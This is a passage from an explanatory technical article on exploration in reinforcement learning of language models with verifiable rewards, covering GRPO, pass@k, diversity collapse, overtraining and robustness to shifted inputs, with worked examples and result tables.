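# Exploration in reinforcement learning of language models, and how well the trained policies withstand shifted inputs

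## How reinforcement learning with a verifier works, and what exploration means in it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model answers a question several times, a program checks each answer, and the training procedure makes answers like the passing ones more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, because a program can easily check those answers by comparing a final number with the known one or running code against tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for refining language models after their first training on raw text. Developers at the time usually scored answers with a reward model, a second neural network that imitates human preferences, but *Tulu 3* used a verification function instead.

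The method drew wide attention within months. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a model whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this kind of reinforcement learning. The model had not first been trained to imitate worked solutions.

Reinforcement learning with a verifier may narrow the range of solutions a model produces, so that a model that once reached an answer by several routes ends up using only one. A model that scores well on the kind of question used in training may also do worse when the questions change. Exploration methods try to counter the narrowing by pushing the model towards answers it would otherwise rarely produce. It is less clear whether they also help with changed questions.

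### One equation, eight answers

One example problem in *DeepSeek-R1* is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

The prompt is the text of the question. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The model thus defines a probability distribution over whole responses, which makes it a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action as the next token, with the reward normally arriving only at the end. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training.

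The verifier is the program that decides whether a rollout passes. DeepSeek-AI had the model put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that simple rules could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The model also received a format reward, weighted equally with the reward for correctness, for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

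That matters here because the equation can be solved correctly in at least two ways. One is to set y = √(a + x), which gives y² = a + x and x² = a − y. Subtracting these leads to y = x + 1, which leaves a quadratic in x. The other is to square twice, which gives a fourth-degree equation in x, and then treat it as a quadratic in a, which factors. A tempting mistake is to square twice and add up all four roots, including those that the squaring introduced, which gives 0. The verifier awards 1 to both correct methods and 0 to the mistake. It would also award 1 to a rollout with two errors that cancel.

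Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses these marks to update the model. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needed an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts for the same prompt with one another. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts and *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16. Groups of eight are also common.

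Suppose two of eight rollouts pass and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, which set the direction and size of the update for each rollout. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a passing rollout gets as much weight as the decisive step.

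Then comes the update. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, which means that by the last batch the policy had already moved away from the version that produced the rollouts. GRPO therefore takes, for each token, the ratio ρ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. With advantage A, training increases

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

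where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Take ε = 0.2 and a token in a passing rollout that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it. Raising that probability to 0.12 counts. Beyond 0.12 the expression goes flat and the token supplies no further push. For a token in a failing rollout the expression goes flat below 0.08. GRPO inherited this device from PPO, and its purpose, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, explain, is to keep a single update from carrying the policy too far from where it began. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

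If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations typically add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy learns nothing from the eight rollouts, even though the verifier judged them all correctly. The same happens when all eight pass, but that is mostly harmless.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a general result for pass-or-fail rewards, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty. The update from one prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average direction that favours the passing rollouts and the average direction that favours the failing ones. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when half the rollouts pass. It is 0.43 when two of eight pass, and zero when all pass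 or all fail.

The division has the side effect of weighting questions differently according to how often the policy solves them, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a difficulty bias. If only one of eight answers passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.00 for each passing answer when four pass. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division.

### A solution that never turns up

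GRPO learns only from the rollouts it samples. If both passing rollouts use the substitution y = √(a + x), the update does not directly reinforce the factoring route, however good it is. Factoring may even become less likely, because probabilities sum to one and raising the probability of the substitution must lower others. Some of that decrease falls on the six failures. How much falls on other correct routes depends on how the network generalises, which we can't determine from the arithmetic alone.

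Bay and Yearick estimated how often all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, leaving no training signal. They used published solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math collection. On a typical visit, this would happen for 44% of the problems with groups of eight attempts and 17% with groups of 64. They treat 11.2% of the problems as giving no signal at any group size, because the model solved them either in all of 64 attempts or in none. This figure is probably too high. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 1%, it fails all 64 attempts about 53% of the time, so some of the problems it never solved are likely ones it would solve rarely.

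In real training runs, the share of training prompts for which a model never samples a correct answer varies widely between models. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, found that over a whole GRPO run this share was 40.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B. For the same models without the training, the shares were 56.9%, 29.8% and 21.8%.

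The fall from 21.8% to 1.3% qualifies the claim that a solution never sampled is never learned. An unsampled solution gets no direct reinforcement, but it can still be learned indirectly because the policy shares its weights across all problems. As *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) points out, learning on problems of medium difficulty can make a similar hard one solvable, even though the hard one contributed no gradient. In versions with a KL penalty, the penalty still acts when the advantages are zero, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that on hard prompts this can also cause drift or even unlearning.

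One response is to train only on groups that contain both passes and failures. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO that also loosens the upper clipping limit, does this by sampling until such groups fill the batch. This makes training more efficient, but it excludes problems that the policy never solves.

### Entropy and pass@k

Two measurements recur in research on narrowing. Entropy describes how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. At a given point in a response it is

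H = −Σ π(v) log π(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and π(v) is that token's probability. Imagine that the policy begins the equation problem with one of two words, "Let" (leading into the substitution) or "Square". If each has probability one half, the entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If training moves the split to 99 to 1, it falls to 0.06. Researchers usually average over the positions in many responses, and they speak of entropy collapse when the average drops rapidly towards zero during training.

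Entropy takes little compute to track, but it measures variety in tokens rather than in strategies. A policy could phrase the substitution in a hundred ways, with high entropy throughout, and never try factoring. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to most of the exploration methods in their survey, which vary single tokens but may leave the overall strategy unchanged.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem with a pass@1 of 1% therefore has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. Researchers treat pass@k at large k as a sign of which solutions a policy can still produce, and a fall in it during training as a sign that the policy has lost some of them.

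In practice nobody knows p. The obvious estimate draws n responses, counts the c correct ones, and puts c/n in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this is biased, and use instead

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses, out of the n drawn, that contain no correct one. With the eight rollouts above (n = 8, c = 2) and k = 4, there are 70 possible sets, of which 15 contain only failures, so the estimate is 79%. The naive formula gives 68%. It comes out too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so errors in estimating p inflate the predicted chance of total failure. Chen and colleagues drew 200 responses per problem for values of k up to 100.

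They also found that the best sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities, depends on k. For one of their models, it was 0.2 at pass@1 and 0.8 at pass@100. Comparing two policies at large k therefore partly compares their temperature settings, and a policy that training has sharpened may look worse than it would with a retuned temperature.

### The exploration problem

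For the earlier example of a problem solved 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains a correct one only about 8% of the time, so the policy must sample about a dozen groups on average before it learns anything directly from the problem. At one success in a thousand, under 1% of groups contain a correct rollout. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes the limiting case, in which GRPO and PPO make no progress because the initial model almost never produces a rewarded response. A language model rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero, so a correct response can usually be sampled in principle, but finding one would take more rollouts than the compute budget allows.

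Reinforcement learning met the same difficulty long before language models. The traditional answer pays the learner extra for going somewhere new. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the general form,

reward = external reward + β × bonus,

where the external reward comes from the task, the bonus measures novelty, and β > 0 is a weight that the researcher picks.

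The oldest exploration bonuses are based on visit counts. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) builds on a 2008 method by Strehl and Littman that adds a bonus of β/√N for an action taken N times before in the same situation. Uncertainty about an average shrinks at about that rate with more observations, so the bonus is larger where the learner has more left to find out. Plain counting fails in large worlds, where almost no situation occurs twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model to predict what a video game's screen would show, and derived an effective number of visits from how much its prediction of a screen improved after seeing that screen once more. Their bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen and 0.005 after a hundred visits.

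The idea became famous through a test on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most published systems scored close to zero because the game awards points so rarely. An agent trained with the bonus learned within 50 million frames to pass consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

Tuyls and colleagues use the same form in GRPO, adding a weighted bonus to the verifier's 0 or 1 before the group comparison. This changes the case where every rollout fails. Suppose that seven of eight rollouts fail through the slip that gives 0, one fails by an unusual route, and only the unusual one earns a bonus. The rewards now differ, so the plain GRPO rule gives the unusual rollout an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. The weight β doesn't affect these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. In an all-wrong group, even a tiny bonus therefore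 has the same effect as a large one. However, the update favours the unusual route, which may or may not be closer to a correct one.

It is hard to define what counts as unusual. Two long responses are almost never identical, so a test for exact repetition would count almost every response as new. Treating low-probability tokens as novel takes little computation, but Yang and colleagues note that a model can then raise its bonus by producing incoherent text. Their survey also covers other ways to encourage exploration, including temperature, entropy terms in the training objective, tree search and ordering problems by difficulty. They found that no published work had compared the bonus methods they list on a shared benchmark.

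Adding randomness does not reliably solve hard problems either. *POPE* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with plain reinforcement learning on problems it mostly could not solve, and the model eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. Methods that encourage token-level exploration made about as many problems solvable, while the policy's entropy rose sharply.

### Four kinds of shift, and what brittleness means

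A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it meets later. The phrase covers very different things, and evidence about one kind says little about the others. For a policy trained on equations like the one above, four kinds matter:

- Reworded prompts. The mathematics stays the same, but the question has new phrasing or the instruction about the answer box is gone.
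- Harder instances of the trained task, such as three nested square roots in place of two.
- A different task, for example a logic puzzle, or a program to write.
- Abilities the verifier never checks. The question may be quite ordinary, and what matters is whether the reasoning is readable, or whether the model admits that it doesn't know.

The last kind of shift differs from the others because the standard of judgement changes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that produced the AIME figures, mixed English and Chinese within a single response and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. Its rewards covered neither language consistency nor those tasks. DeepSeek-AI later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

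The effect of reinforcement learning on abstention is less clear. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) counts how many factual questions models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct skipped 1,136, while a reasoning model of the same family and size, trained with reinforcement learning, skipped 103. On the questions that all the models of that size attempted, the reasoning model was less accurate (10.0% versus 12.5%), and its stated confidence matched its accuracy less closely. But a third model, trained only to imitate written reasoning, skipped 102 and did about as badly on the rest. At larger scale, DeepSeek-R1 skipped far fewer questions than its predecessor DeepSeek-V3 and was both more accurate and better calibrated. The habit of always answering seems real, but these results don't show that training with a verifier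 causes it.

Brittleness here means a measured large loss of accuracy, or a measured change to a worse strategy, under a distribution shift. The loss has to be compared with that of the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Problems with three nested roots are harder for any model, so a fall from 80% to 60% on them means little by itself. If the base model falls only from 40% to 35% on the same change, the training has added brittleness. The drop must also exceed the noise, which is substantial. Tu and colleagues report that changing the prompt template or the selection of test problems moves accuracy by several points.

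The verifier's pass rate during training is evidence about the training prompts and little else. It can rise in the same way whether the policy has learned to solve nested radicals or solves them only under one particular instruction. Once the model is in use, there is often no verifier, and users have never seen the prompt template used in training.

There are two separate hypotheses about exploration. The diversity hypothesis is that exploration methods preserve diversity. If it is right, a policy trained with such a method should keep a higher pass@k at large k, or more distinct correct solutions, than one trained with plain GRPO on the same problems. The robustness hypothesis is that preserved diversity makes a policy more robust. When a new wording or a third square root makes the substitution fail, a policy that still gives some probability to factoring can still solve the problem that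 way.

The robustness hypothesis is much harder to test. A solution route that the policy takes 1% of the time is little use to someone who asks once, unless changing the question makes that route more likely. The routes a policy has kept might also all fail on the same changed question. And an exploration method could make a policy more robust for a reason unrelated to diversity, for instance by letting it learn from hard problems that plain GRPO skips. A convincing test would take policies that are equally accurate on the training problems but have kept different numbers of routes, and compare them on changed questions.

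## What pass@k shows about solutions lost in training

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model comes from giving the trained model and its base model hundreds of attempts at the same problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, mostly used mathematics models that another project had trained with GRPO from Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 128 responses per problem on most tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and were sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

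The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate math and science problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained model at k = 128. The same crossover appeared in programming and in mathematics with diagrams.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find its existing solutions more often but teaches it no new reasoning. On AIME 2024, the trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and all 19 were among the 23 that its base model solved. In a block of coding problems, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23, including all but one of those 20. The trained model's responses also resembled ones the base model would readily produce, though this check covered only two problems.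 Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, gave a 7B model a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but it still fell short of the base model's. Temperature alone therefore doesn't explain the crossover.

Their own training run, on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems, complicates the conclusion. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier test.

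| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 steps. Over that stage, pass@256 barely fell, and on MATH500 the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by about three points, while pass@256 fell by more than four. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1%. So at least up to k = 256, whether the base model outperforms the trained one depends a good deal on how long training lasts.

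### Why the reward allows narrowing

Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that always gives the same correct answer gets the same pass-or-fail reward as one that spreads its probability over every correct answer. For the nested-root equation, a policy that always uses substitution and one that splits evenly between substitution and factoring both get a reward of 1.

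Sampling then favours whichever route is already common. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive the expected change in an option's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. For an option v with probability π(v) and advantage A(v), the change is proportional to

π(v) × [ (1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u) ],

where the sum runs over the other options u. If the advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices, this reduces to π(v)A(v).

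Suppose the policy uses substitution 30% of the time and factoring 3%, and makes a mistake in the remaining 67%. Both correct routes have the same advantage, but the logit for substitution rises ten times as fast because the policy samples it ten times as often. At first, both routes become more likely and mistakes become less likely. Later, when the split might be 90% substitution, 5% factoring and 5% mistakes, factoring loses probability even though every rollout that uses it passes.

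A KL penalty ought to break the tie. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy is the base model with each response's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. As β shrinks, this approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones in their original proportions. That would be ideal, but a real network may be unable to represent it, and then the penalty affects which imperfect policy training favors.

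In one of Dymetman's examples, three of the five possible outputs are correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the base model's mix of correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The narrower policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

Dymetman also trained a tiny model that writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of last token depended only on the middle one, so it could not represent the filtered model. Training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token when β was 0.2, and on just one sequence when β was 0.1. The restriction is artificial, and Dymetman treats the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction, but a version without the restriction also collapsed under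 gradient training when β was small.

Yue and colleagues tried a penalty with a weight of 0.001. Compared with no penalty, pass@1 was about the same and pass@128 was much lower. Dymetman's argument explains why such a weak penalty might not help, but not why it would lower pass@128.

Losing a solution method in training does not by itself lower pass@k. If a policy replaces factoring with substitution on an equation that both can solve, its chance of a correct answer stays the same, and so does its pass@k. Pass@k falls only when the policy also drops factoring on problems where substitution fails. Detecting a loss that leaves pass@k unchanged requires counting distinct solutions, which can be done exactly in a few settings, such as the Countdown number game.

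Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, works this out for a policy that chooses among strategies shared across problems. Suppose 60% of a set of equations can be solved only by substitution, another 30% only by factoring, and the rest by neither. A policy that uses substitution 90% of the time and factoring otherwise has a pass@1 of 57% and a pass@256 of almost 90%. Raising substitution to 99.9% lifts pass@1 to 60% but cuts pass@256 to 67%, because the chance that at least one of the 256 attempts uses factoring is now only about 23%.

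Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. The base model outperforms the trained model at large k only if success rates also fall on the hardest problems. The theorem assumes that the strategies and their success rates are fixed, so the policy can neither invent a strategy nor get better at one. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" depends heavily on that assumption.

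### Training for too long

The example with 99.9% substitution resembles what happens late in real training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 training problems of MATH for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight rollouts per problem. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and a set of olympiad problems went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64.3% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved in at least seven of the eight rollouts, up from 16.0%.

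Overtraining is continued practice on problems the model already solves some of the time, which can add almost nothing to their pass@256 while still sharpening the policy everywhere else. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. For k = 256, this factor is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8.

To test the idea, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it failed in all eight rollouts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate.

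Plain GRPO skips groups in which every sampled answer fails. Here those failures kept a reward of −1, so the update made the sampled wrong answers less likely and shifted probability to other answers, with no correct answer to reinforce. The higher pass@256 may therefore reflect a more spread-out policy rather than anything learned about the hard problems. That would still count as preserved diversity, but it is weaker evidence for new reasoning.

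Bayesian Boundary Gating, the proposed method, turns the same idea into a weight for each problem. It starts by assuming that every success rate p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After m successes in n rollouts, p follows a Beta(m + 1, n − m + 1) distribution, and the weight is the expected value of k(1 − p)^(k−1). With n = 8 and k = 256, the weight is 8.73 for no successes, 0.27 for one, and below 0.01 for two or more. The main experiments use k = 16, which gives weights of 6.00, 2.09, 0.66 and 0.19 for zero to three successes. The method drops problems with four or more successes. It also reduces the weight of passing rollouts to 0.3, a technique taken from an earlier method called W-RF.

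The table compares gating with W-RF alone, run for the full 20 epochs or stopped after five. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent.

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
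| Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Gating matches or beats the base model at k = 256 on all four benchmarks, though its pass@1 is one or two points lower than full W-RF's on three of them. Stopping training early recovers much of what gating does, including 3.7 of the 4.8 points on OlympiadBench and about half of the gap on Minerva. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems, and each method was trained only once.

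*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a similar result for another protective method, tested on one model family. Most of that method's advantage came from continuing to solve problems that the base model could already solve.

### Does one success in eight settle a problem?

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that if a model solves a problem just once in eight rollouts, its pass@256 on that problem has no room to improve. They treat the observed rate of 1/8 as the true rate, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 1. They add that any problem likely enough to produce a success in eight tries must also have a pass@256 close to 1.

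This is wrong for rare solutions. If a problem has a true success rate of 0.5%, about 4% of groups of eight samples will contain at least one success. Such a group would make the problem look finished, although its pass@256 is only about 72%.

How often this matters depends on the mix of problems. If a training set has 1,000 problems that the model solves 0.5% of the time and 100 that it solves 12.5% of the time, each kind would contribute about 39 groups with exactly one success. Half of the supposedly saturated problems would then still have plenty of room to improve. Assuming that all success rates are equally likely hides this, because it makes very low rates uncommon, when they may be the most common rates on a hard training set.

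The opposite error is also frequent. According to the paper's appendix, a problem with a pass@256 of 99% still yields no success in 86.6% of groups of eight samples. Problems with no successes in a group therefore include some that the model can already solve given enough samples, as well as unsolved ones.

This weakens the argument more than it weakens the gating method. With k = 16, problems with one success keep about a third of the weight of those with none. The measured decline between epochs 5 and 20 doesn't depend on the argument. The stronger claim that an update on a problem with one success can't expand what the model can solve does not hold, because such an update may raise a low success rate and may also help with other problems.

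### Lucky guesses and Cover@τ

In mathematics, a large k also rewards guessing, because the verifier usually checks only the final number. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. The base model reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts, but picking one of the 30 values at random would already score about 99% at k = 128.

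AIME is less vulnerable to guessing, but guesses can still inflate its scores at large k. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of 64%. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing alone explains the base models' lead. The programming results also support this, because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

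Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ, which makes the required reliability explicit. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half the problems and never the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model's Cover@τ falls from 100% at τ = 0.2 to 0% at τ = 0.8, while the second's is 50% at both thresholds.

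Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ.

At k = 1, all values of τ count equally. At k = 256, half the weight falls below τ = 0.27%, so the result depends mostly on problems the model almost never solves.

The choice of τ changes which training method looks best. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of algebra problem and tested it on integration. At τ = 0.2, GRPO had the highest coverage, 66.0%, compared with 62.0% for KL-Cov (a variant designed to prevent entropy collapse) and 60.0% for PPO. At τ = 0.8, KL-Cov had 56.3%, PPO 55.7% and GRPO 48.7%. On harder versions of five other mathematical tasks, KL-Cov led at both thresholds, with 33.6% at τ = 0.2 and 23.3% at τ = 0.8, while the base model's coverage fell from 14.9% to 1.1%.

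This makes the base model's breadth less useful than it appears, at least for anyone who will ask only once. But Cover@τ doesn't measure diversity, because a policy with one reliable route per problem gets a full score. It also still counts lucky final answers as successes, though less often. Rare solutions are also valuable when someone can make many attempts and check them, for example by running tests on code.

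### Whether training adds abilities

Chen and colleagues object that pass@256 could fall even if a model gains new abilities, because it could lose more than it gains. Across AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, their base model failed all 256 attempts at 265 problems. After two epochs of training, 70 of these problems had at least one correct response, but only three had five or more.

Many of the 70 are probably due to chance. A problem with an unchanged success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 attempts and a 72% chance of being solved in the next. If training changed nothing, chance should produce about as many gains as losses. By epoch 20 the model had gained 38 problems and lost 152, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times. So the losses are real, while the gains could be mostly noise, apart from a few that look solid because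 the model solved them repeatedly.

Those who argue that training stays within the base model's reach state this in terms of support, the set of responses to which a policy gives some probability. Nearly every response meets that definition, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, count only correct responses whose probability exceeds a small threshold, roughly those that would appear in a large but finite sample. Using up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks, they found that ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5B model with unusually long training, kept 2,388 solutions, gained 48 and lost 175. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14B model, gained 16 and lost 23. Losses outnumbered gains for every model they tested, but for the larger models both were very small compared with the number of solutions kept.

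Some of their supporting evidence is weaker. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B base model had a pass@8192 of 93.3%, compared with 83.3% after the earlier version of that training, but guessing answers at random would score above 99.9% at that k. They also report that the entropy of final answers fell in every trained model, even where token entropy rose. In DAPO-32B, for example, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. This supports the worry that token entropy is a poor measure of how varied the solutions are. But when a problem has one correct answer, answer entropy usually falls as accuracy improves, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost any correct way of solving the problem.

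Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by looking at how training changes over time. Early on, updates mostly reinforce good options that the policy samples often, rather than better ones it rarely samples. Once the common options approach their maximum, their updates shrink, and a rare but better option can catch up. On this account, short training narrows the range of solutions a model produces, but longer training can broaden it.

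Their worked example works only if the rare option earns a higher reward than the common one. A pass-or-fail verifier gives two correct solutions the same reward, so a group containing only those two would produce no update. The account is more plausible for single tokens, since one opening word may lead to a correct answer more often than another. It also does not fit well with the longer runs by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, in which pass@256 kept falling, though those runs may have ended before any recovery.

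Yao and colleagues' remedy, based on the theory, is to update only on rollouts that score below their group's average. After training on MATH, this version of GRPO had a pass@256 of 66.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 46.7% for both plain GRPO and the base model, a difference of six problems out of 30. Its pass@1 was 9.5%, close to plain GRPO's 9.2% and above the base model's 6.4%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model and the modified version reached 100% at k = 256, while plain GRPO reached 90.6%. The 100% scores mean little, since guessing would achieve them. Plain GRPO's score is more informative, because it means the model never picked the right option in 256 attempts on about one question in eleven.

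The clearest case of an added ability comes from mazes. Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as input, on mazes with paths of up to five steps and two turns. The base model's success rate on mazes of five or more steps stayed at zero through 512 attempts, and a check with 1,024 attempts gave the same result. The trained model solved some mazes of six and seven steps, longer than any in its training.

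Random moves would find a given five-step path within 512 tries about 39% of the time, so the base model must have been failing systematically. Overcoming such a failure is still a real gain, and one that is hard to describe as finding an existing solution more often. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined networks trained on arithmetic and concluded that training had changed the final output distribution without reshaping the internal representations of reasoning errors.

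The two results may differ because of the reward as well as the task. Shen and colleagues rewarded the model for every correct step before its first wrong turn, so it could learn from its attempts even if it never reached the exit. A pass-or-fail verifier would have given all of those attempts zero. They also gave the model extra practice on the shortest and longest training mazes.

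## Counting lost solutions exactly in the Countdown game

In the Countdown number game, a program can list every correct solution, so researchers can count the lost solutions that pass@k doesn't detect. The player gets three or four numbers and must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. For example, 2, 3 and 6 can make 12 in exactly two ways, 2 × 3 + 6 and (6 − 2) × 3, not counting reorderings such as 6 + 3 × 2. A policy that always answers 2 × 3 + 6 has a perfect pass@k on this problem but produces only half of the solutions.

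Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, call this fraction solution coverage. For one problem and n sampled responses,

coverage = (distinct correct solutions among the n responses) / (all correct solutions),

and they average it over problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with PPO, saving the model every 25 steps. They also evaluated a public series of checkpoints from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The tests used 320 responses per problem, on 150 held-out problems for PPO and 135 for GRPO. A second solver, which shared no code with the first, produced the same complete list of solutions for all 500 problems they checked.

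| Run and step | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.5 | 41.6 | 0.189 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 0.467 |
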